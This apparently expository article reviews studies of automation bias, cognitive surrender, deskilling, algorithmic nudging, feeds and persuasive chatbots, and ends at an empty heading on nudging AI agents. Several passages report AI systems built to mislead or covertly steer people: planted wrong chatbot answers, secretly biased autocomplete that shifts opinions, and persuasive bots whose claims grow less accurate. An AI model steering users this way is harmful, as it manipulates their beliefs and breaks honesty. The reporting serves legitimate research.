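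Something like this happened in Skitka's experiment. Students who had the aid gave about six fewer correct responses than students who didn't on the 12 events where it failed, but about 11 more on the other 88, so they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Unlike the doctor, though, they could have avoided many of their errors by glancing at a gauge they knew was always right. Checking would have taken some attention away from steering, but following all six wrong instructions was probably not the best they could do.

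Well-earned trust also makes these errors more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of them when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A high rate of automation bias could therefore be a sign that the aid is reliable.

We can judge people's control better by whether their decisions would change with the evidence than by their error rate. Most people in these experiments pass this test at least partly. Pathologists gave less weight to the AI's poorer estimates, and cadets switched almost twice as often when they were told the adviser had been thoroughly tested. A student who obeys the aid whatever the gauges show has handed over control of that task, even though she still presses the buttons.

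Bengio and colleagues treat automation bias as a risk to autonomy, which they divide into agency and authenticity (having values and motives of one's own). Both depend on competence, which includes understanding and planning. Automation bias affects competence, because a person who acts on a false belief is less likely to get what they want. Whether it affects authenticity is less clear, because a pathologist who accepts a wrong cell count still wants an accurate diagnosis.

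Companion chatbots might more directly affect what people want, but the evidence that Bengio and colleagues review is mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce it or have no measurable effect. Bengio and colleagues also point out that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI, little access to data on real use, and few long-term studies. They call it highly speculative that individual losses of autonomy could add up to wider social harm.

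When the doctor follows the AI, her patients as a group are better off, but the four she would have diagnosed correctly without it are worse off. A second opinion won't help them if it comes from a doctor who follows the same AI.

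## What happens to thinking and skill when AI supplies the answer?

A person who accepts a wrong answer from a machine may have thought hard and missed the mistake, or may not have thought at all. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when someone hands part of a mental task to a tool but still judges the result. A diner who splits a bill with a calculator, and notices that $400 each can't be right, has offloaded only the arithmetic. In cognitive surrender, the person accepts the result without judging it. Either habit could have lasting effects if people get worse at tasks they stop doing themselves, or never learn to do them.

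### Trick puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents, because with a $1 pen the notebook would cost $11 and the total would be $12.

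In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone, while 238 could consult or ignore an on-screen chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o). Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on a random selection of puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, always with a short explanation.

People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it had the right answer and 31.5 percent when it had the wrong one. The chatbot group's figures include the puzzles on which they never opened it, nearly half of the total.

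When people consulted the chatbot, they gave its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. The second figure leaves out people who did not consult it. People consulted it on 52.8 percent of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed wrong advice on about 42 percent of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). Some of them would have made the same mistake anyway, because the planted answer was the one that tempts people working alone, who got 54.2 percent of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is therefore a better measure of the harm.

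Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. A small rise was justified, since the chatbot was right about half the time and people with access did about five points better overall. But people who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than the others.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but no more likely to follow wrong advice. The third, with 450 people, tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, this group rejected its answer 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. Everyone offered the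 money also got the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. The feedback may explain much of the difference, because it let people discover that the chatbot made mistakes.

### How accurate does the AI have to be?

Shaw and Nave's figures make it possible to work out when access to a chatbot helps. If the chatbot is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, people who have it will solve

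71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

percent of them. This equals the 45.8 percent that people solve alone when

*p* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 0.36

If people behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's quality, access would raise their accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36 percent of the time.

The threshold is below 45.8 percent, which is odd because it means people could benefit from a chatbot that was worse at the puzzles than they were. If they had opened it at random and copied whatever it said, they would have gained only if it was more accurate than they were. They must therefore have been somewhat selective. They rejected 20.2 percent of the wrong answers they saw but only 7.3 percent of the right ones, and they may also have consulted the chatbot mainly on puzzles they would have got wrong alone.

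The same behaviour looks too cautious with a very good chatbot. If the chatbot were right 95 percent of the time, the formula predicts that people would solve 69 percent of the puzzles, whereas someone who copied every answer would solve 95 percent.

The third experiment gives a different threshold for people who are trying hard.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
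|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Pay and feedback made people better at resisting wrong answers but improved their unaided work even more, so a bad chatbot could lower their performance by more. The last two thresholds are rough because each person in the third experiment did only one puzzle without AI.

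An ordinary chatbot would now solve nearly all such puzzles, so access to one would help all three groups. The thresholds are more relevant to questions that chatbots still answer unreliably, though people might also behave differently on those questions.

### Did people surrender?

To separate surrender from offloading, Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments, which included 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. They looked at the attempts in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73.2 percent of these, the person gave the chatbot's answer, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7 percent, the person rejected it and solved the puzzle, which they count as offloading. In the other 7.1 percent, the person rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

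This method uses people's answers to infer how they thought. It counts people as having surrendered even if they read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing, or had already decided that the pen cost $1 and opened the chatbot to check. It doesn't count a person who copied a right answer without reading the question, even though that person relied on the chatbot completely.

Some evidence suggests that scrutiny helped. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, did better when the chatbot was wrong, and people who trusted AI more did worse. But it is reasonable to trust a chatbot that has usually been right when you have no warning that researchers have tampered with it. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Shaw said in an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive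 surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) that the key issue is whether people know when AI is helping them think and when it is thinking for them.

In the third experiment, a few cents and some feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. That counts against the word "surrender", which also suggests that people have given something up for good. Their behavior is probably better described as a default that they can change when they see a reason to.

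The planted errors limit how far these results apply. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and anyone could have caught its mistakes with simple arithmetic. Real chatbots make fewer mistakes on most questions, but the mistakes are often harder to check. People who rarely see an error may also become less watchful, so outside the laboratory they could see far fewer wrong answers but follow a larger share of them.

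### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who knows that they don't know something can look it up, ask someone or put off the decision. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments, with 3,132 people, that tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online so that the language model would almost always make up a wrong answer.

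In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The results were similar when the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, as AI summaries do in many search engines. People then declined 1 percent of the questions, compared with 35 percent without the advice.

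People with AI were also wrong more often and much more confident. With no money at stake, they answered 9.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for people without AI. Some of them must therefore have dropped an answer they would have got right, so the AI was doing more than filling gaps in their knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

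In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, so answering made sense only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In one of these, people with AI answered 16 percent of the questions correctly, declined 8 percent and got the other 76 percent wrong, losing an average of six cents per question. People without AI got 27 percent right, declined 41 percent and lost an average of about half a cent per question.

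Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know it was wrong. If a friend who has seen the film says the turtle is green, it is reasonable to answer "green", even if the friend is mistaken. Whether the participants were reasonable depends on how much reason they had to think the AI was reliable, which the experiments did not measure.

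The film questions are also an extreme case. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried them on three newer models, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, most of the extra answers they give will be correct, but they may no longer be able to tell which ones are wrong.

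### Do doctors lose skills they already have?

All of these experiments measured people's answers while they had access to the AI. To find out whether AI has a lasting effect, researchers have to take it away and test people again.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before the centres introduced the system, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). In the three months after, they found adenomas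 in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4 percent).

If AI caused the fall, these doctors either lost some of their skill or stopped using it fully. The second seems more likely, since each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. People don't usually forget in three months what they have practised for decades, but they can easily start looking less carefully. Earlier research found that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance over the screen when AI is marking it. Reduced attention should be easier to reverse than lost skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

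AI may not have caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so something else that changed that winter could be responsible. The later patients were somewhat younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for examination. The doctors found nearly the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had made the doctors less skilled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that AI had made clinicians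 lose skills.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. The last figure partly reflects a change in the kind of patient, and after adjusting for this, the researchers found no significant difference between the first and last periods.

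Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, and any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skills because they never relied on the AI, which didn't help them find more polyps. The trial is also too small to rule out a drop of a few percentage points, and because it counted only larger polyps, it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

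### What do people learn when AI does the work?

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an essay-writing experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better known than the colonoscopy studies but provides less evidence about skill. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After writing their first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote from it correctly, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

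This shows lower effort. Someone who lets ChatGPT write an essay will remember less of it, just as a passenger remembers less of the route than the driver does. Only 18 people returned for a final session, in which nine former ChatGPT users wrote without it. Their brain connections were weaker than those of people who had always written unaided, but the unaided group had already had three sessions of practice at writing that way. Critics have objected to the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, and inconsistencies in the reported results. The experiment did not establish that anyone had become a worse writer.

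*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured learning more directly. In the study, 52 programmers completed two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the marks. Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers worked, gives average scores of 50 and 67 percent in its summary, a slightly larger gap. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

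These programmers gained less of a new skill, or none of it, but lost nothing they had known before. The gap between the two groups was widest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group also reported learning less, so they were at least partly aware of what they had missed.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups. The 12 who handed over the coding, or had the AI find their mistakes, averaged about 33 percent. The 12 who asked it to explain things, including some who also had it write the code, averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people with no AI. This doesn't prove that asking for explanations helps, because the participants chose their own approach, and more curious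 programmers may ask more questions and also learn more.

Within days, Goedecke complained in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes you slower and dumber. The study tested one small skill a few minutes after participants first encountered it, and participants were told to work as fast as they could. A programmer who expects to use Trio once may be right not to learn it. But the early trials suggest that it is hard to get people to work without AI. In one, 35 percent of the participants meant to work alone used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so in the next trial after explicit warnings.

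Two other studies suggest the same thing but are not conclusive. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse in the final part. But people chose whether to ask, so some who did may simply have found the puzzles harder. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't stop people from using AI, and checked which of them went on to supervised contests that ban it. Yao concludes that the qualifying rounds let through people who use AI alongside practice and screen out those who use it in place of practice. The two kinds of programmer could submit equally good work to Codeforces, so nobody could tell them apart from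 that work alone.

### AI that teaches

AI can also help people gain knowledge, and perhaps skill, faster than a good class would. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, reports a randomized trial with 194 physics students. Each student studied one topic in class, with group exercises and help from instructors, and another at home with an AI tutor. The typical gain on a test straight afterwards was more than twice as large with the tutor.

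The tutor was very different from the assistant in the coding experiment. It was instructed to lead students through one step at a time without giving away the full solution, and the teachers had supplied correct worked answers to keep it from making mistakes. Students could also work at their own pace, which might explain some of the benefit. Like Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the test came too soon to show what anyone would remember a month later.

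Evidence of a similar benefit in medicine is weaker. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared later work by doctors who had trained with AI markings on the screen with that of doctors who had trained without them. Those who had trained with AI did better, but the study included only six doctors and relied on old records instead of assigning training at random.

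*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the controlled experiments and finds that AI often improves people's work at the time, while their later unaided ability stays the same or falls, depending heavily on how the AI is designed. It also notes that these experiments measure learning only in small groups. AI companies have usage records for millions of people, but those records show the work people produce with AI, not what they could do without it. The paper therefore doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning across society, though nobody has the data to rule that out.

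### Does losing a skill matter if the tool is always there?

Most people can no longer shoe a horse or use a slide rule, and they are no worse off for it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in a published letter about the Polish colonoscopy study. They prefer the term "skill reallocation", because a doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can concentrate more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and judging which growths are dangerous. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilots, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is absent or misleading. To prevent this, they suggest measuring doctors' work with and without AI and scheduling regular practice without it.

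The Polish study shows only a fall in detection, although their letter claims that it shows reallocation already happening. Budzyń and colleagues did not report that the doctors had become better at anything else, and the time that AI saves may or may not go into other skills.

The Polish figures can at least show how much depends on the tool being there. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that doctors who found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients find them in 36.5 percent with AI, but that their unaided rate drops to 22.4 percent. If they use AI in a share *s* of examinations, their overall rate is

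36.5*s* + 22.4(1 − *s*)

which is higher than the original 28.4 percent if *s* is more than about 43 percent. A hospital that always has the AI on would find many more adenomas despite the lost skill, while one that uses it on one day in five would find fewer.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors point out that those trials may overstate AI's benefit, because doctors in the unaided groups may have lost some skill. If the 8.1 points are a gain over the reduced rate of 22.4 percent, the rate with AI is only 30.5 percent, and the hospital must use AI in at least 74 percent of examinations to benefit overall. If AI doesn't help experienced doctors, as in Norway, no gain offsets any loss of skill.

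The comparison with calculators is also too favourable to chatbots in some ways. Calculators almost never make mistakes, cost very little, and keep working if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. A company can raise the price of a chatbot, change how it behaves or withdraw it, and a worker who can't do the job without it has to accept the new terms. Calculator users also still decide which sum to do. Someone who asks a chatbot how to plan for retirement may let it decide what to calculate as well. They would then need much more knowledge to notice a bad plan, and human supervision of AI depends on the same knowledge.

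The Polish doctors had decades of experience, and could probably recover their old habits by practising without AI. But Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another of the letters, worry that trainees who wait for the AI's markings may never learn to search the bowel systematically. The evidence doesn't yet support this, as the less experienced doctors in Norway were no worse after using AI. However, they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so the trial didn't test what happens to doctors who use AI from their first day.

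Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a strict rule for such cases. They would test people from time to time with the AI off and calculate

(*Q*₂ − *Q*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

where *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are a person's unaided scores at the times *t*₁ and *t*₂. An organization should then improve the joint work of people and AI only in ways that keep this rate from falling below zero. The measurement is a good idea, and it is essentially what the colonoscopy researchers did. The rule is too strict, though, because it would have forbidden the calculator as soon as anyone got slower at long division. It is better suited to skills that people will need when the tool fails, or that they need in order to learn something else. A pupil who never learns to add fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a calculator in her pocket.

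Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI developers are neglecting the problem. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences and found none on deskilling. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only ten were on any threat to users' thinking or mental health. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and a neglected risk isn't necessarily a large one. Their point about incentives is more persuasive. They want AI systems to prompt users to think for themselves and sometimes to stop using the system, but a company that profits from heavy use has little reason to build that unless customers or the law demand it.

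## How strongly do algorithms steer what people choose and believe?

People who never use a chatbot still see machine predictions throughout the day, in the order of their search results, the videos in their feed and the words their email program suggests. Many go with whatever comes first, though they are free to ignore it.

Behavioural scientists call this kind of influence a nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*, define it as a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts behaviour without removing any option or altering incentives much. A cafeteria nudges its customers if it puts salad in front of the lasagne, but not if it doubles the price of the lasagne. Automatic enrolment in pension plans is a standard example of a successful nudge. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a study of new American employees, in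 which 49 percent joined a plan when they had to sign up and 86 percent stayed in when they were enrolled automatically and could opt out.

In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that algorithms have made the nudge much stronger. Her example of a simple nudge is a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps instead suggests a route for one car in current traffic and works out another if the driver ignores it. Yeung calls this a hypernudge. It is personalized, constantly updated from data and hard to notice, and a company can apply it to millions of people at once.

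*Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. According to Mills, personalization alone doesn't make a hypernudge. For example, some American schools texted students different reminders about their financial aid forms depending on how far each had got, and a short computer script was enough to do this.

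### How a feed learns what to show

Suppose a video app has shown a viewer 100 cooking videos and he finished 50 of them. From this record and the behavior of similar viewers, the app estimates a 50 percent chance that he will finish the next cooking video and a 20 percent chance that he will finish a celebrity video. It ranks the available videos by these estimates and shows him the top ones, which are mostly about cooking. Then it records what he finishes and what he skips, revises its estimates and ranks again. If he gets bored of cooking, the videos will change within days or even minutes.

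The app collects viewing data only on the videos it shows. This viewer might finish 60 percent of celebrity videos, but the app ranks them too low to show them and so never collects the data that would correct the ranking.

Intervening in such a loop can have the opposite of the intended effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform that wanted users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a randomly chosen group of users a feed that ranked short videos of celebrities urging viewers to sleep higher than usual. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign, and its total use by 2.18 percent. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

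Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. The reminders gave it new evidence that these users liked such videos, and it kept recommending similar ones. In the example, a temporary boost of 40 points would lift celebrity videos above cooking videos. The viewer would finish 60 out of 100 celebrity videos, so the app would keep ranking them first after the boost ended.

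Because the platform chose the group at random, the campaign almost certainly caused the increase. How it did so is less certain, though the users' feeds did shift towards related videos afterwards. Nobody at the platform intended this result. The algorithm had become better at predicting what people would watch late at night, including videos some of them may have regretted watching.

### How well do ordinary nudges work?

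In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies of nudges. They measured each effect by Cohen's *d*, which is

*d* = (average of the nudged group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is the typical spread between people. The average was 0.43. As Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, explains, an effect of this size on intelligence would raise people's IQ by about six and a half points.

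The published studies may be a misleading sample, however. If 1,000 teams tested a nudge that does nothing, about 25 would find a statistically significant benefit by chance. If only those 25 published, the nudge would look effective. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this publication bias and calculated that the average effect would fall to 0.31 after correcting for moderate bias and to 0.08 after correcting for severe bias.

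Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Their method estimates how much more likely significant results were to be published, and whether small, imprecise studies reported suspiciously large effects. They found an average effect of 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022) and got similar results. Dung notes that Mertens and her colleagues disputed none of the critics' main objections.

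| Analysis of the same studies | Average effect (*d*) | Share of the control group that the average nudged person would exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens, no correction | 0.43 | 67% |
| Mertens, moderate bias | 0.31 | 62% |
| Mertens, severe bias | 0.08 | 53% |
| Maier and colleagues, all results | 0.04 | 52% |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise result from each study | 0.11 | 54% |
| Szaszi and colleagues, three methods | −0.01 to 0.08 | 50–53% |

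(The last column assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve.)

It is a little too strong to say there is "no evidence" that nudges work on average. In the first of Maier and colleagues' analyses, the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as a small positive one. In the second, the data favoured a positive effect by about three to one, which is weak evidence that nudges work.

Large trials give a clearer estimate of how much nudges change behaviour. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the results of all 126 trials run by two big American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments, so publication bias could not affect the average. Dung reports that these nudges changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. A typical academic study had about 500 participants and could reliably detect only effects above 6.3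 points, so studies that found a significant effect would tend to overstate it. The nudge units' trials typically had about 10,000 participants and could detect effects of 0.8 points.

The average nudge has a small effect, but effects vary widely. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as one of the few kinds of nudge with large and consistent effects, and automatic enrolment changed the outcome for 37 in every 100 new employees. Wording can matter too. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026), a language model explained to 529 people why it was recommending certain coffees and hotels. Plain facts about sustainability did not change what people picked. When the model framed the same facts persuasively, 69 percent picked a sustainable option, and when it mentioned what other people choose, 67 percent did. Both shares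 were significantly higher than among people who got no sustainability information.

Because effects vary this much, the low average is only partly reassuring about algorithms. Suppose a company tests 40 versions of a sign-up page whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If it measures the effects accurately and keeps the best version, it will typically gain about four points. A government that sends one letter gets something closer to the average effect. Yeung cites a report that Facebook was changing its feed algorithm two or three times a week in 2015. Companies rarely publish such tests, so outsiders can't tell how much companies gain from them.

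### Writing with a biased assistant

An autocomplete tool can influence people as they write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that was secretly biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

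Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two follow-up experiments with 2,582 people in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could insert by pressing tab. Afterwards, their opinions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions.

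The AI's suggestions must have done more than give people good arguments they hadn't thought of. The researchers tested this by giving another group a list of the AI's arguments before they wrote, and the list had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance, then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people with the assistant again moved towards the AI's, while the control group's did not change. About three-quarters of the people with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

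The researchers warned some people beforehand that the AI was biased and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Warnings may fail because people don't know what they would have thought without the suggestions, so they don't know how much to correct their views.

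Half a point is a large shift for a few minutes of writing, but nobody knows how long it lasts, because the researchers measured opinions only in the short term. They also deliberately made the assistant argue one side. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an American election. That may be true of a close race, but survey answers given straight after writing an essay may not predict how people vote.

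### How writers can be steered and feel in control

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the shift happens. They gave 19 people a biased assistant, then interviewed each person while replaying a recording of their session. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's earlier experiment.

The assistant made a suggestion whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, which is often when people are working out what to say next. Writers stopped thinking about what to write, read the suggestion and considered whether they agreed with it. Many accepted it as long as it didn't contradict them, then adapted it with their own wording or a story from their own lives, so the idea came to feel like theirs. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

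Participants could reject or edit anything the assistant suggested, and they said this made them feel in control. But they could not choose which ideas it offered. Some wrote about a suggested topic in order to argue against it, so the assistant influenced what they wrote about even when they disagreed with it.

In the larger set of sessions, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic made the odds of the writer mentioning it 3.97 times as high. If 20 percent of writers would otherwise have mentioned a topic, about 50 percent would mention it after seeing a suggestion. When only the words writers typed themselves were counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise the share from 20 percent to about 29 percent.

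These figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone who had begun to write about loneliness would get more suggestions about loneliness. A comparison between the groups is more reliable, because people were randomly assigned to an assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. On average, people took 31 percent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, partly because they had to read its suggestions.

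### Do ranked feeds change political opinions?

The largest tests of social media feeds found little effect on opinion. For three months around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to show consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In a parallel experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. Both teams published their results in 2023.

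Three months may be too short to undo the effects of using a ranked feed for years. Facebook also took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its ranked feed may have shown less misinformation than usual.

A later experiment on X suggests that turning an algorithm off may not reverse its effect on users' political views. Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they still saw those activists' posts after switching to the chronological feed. Neither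 switch changed which party people identified with.

Changing what a feed promotes can also affect people's feelings. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported an experiment in which about 1,250 volunteers used a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. The extension moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy down for some volunteers and up for others. Feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer or colder, respectively, on a 100-point scale. That effect is small, but the experiment lasted only ten days and changed only the order of one type of post. The researchers did not need X's permission, and X's own engineers could change far more about the feed.

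### Chatbots that argue

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive combination of model and instructions moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were roughly 40 to 50 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and over a third of their effect remained a month later.

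In Hackenburg's experiment, tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Filling the conversation with factual claims helped much more, but it also made the claims less accurate. The small effect of tailoring counts against the idea that algorithms are powerful mainly because they know each person's weaknesses. Another 2025 experiment, by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, supports that idea. In debates with 900 people, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about the person, such as age and politics, but without those facts it had no clear advantage. Hackenburg's experiment deserves more weight because it was far larger, though neither experiment gave the AI the years of browsing records that a big platform holds.

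Opinions about candidates in a well-known race seem harder to change. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards Trump. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points.

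All these people had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few voters would do with a campaign's bot. They could see that it was arguing with them and could check its claims. People who change their minds because of facts have lost no control over their beliefs. Hackenburg's results are worrying mainly because the methods that persuaded more people also produced more false claims.

### AI agents can be nudged too

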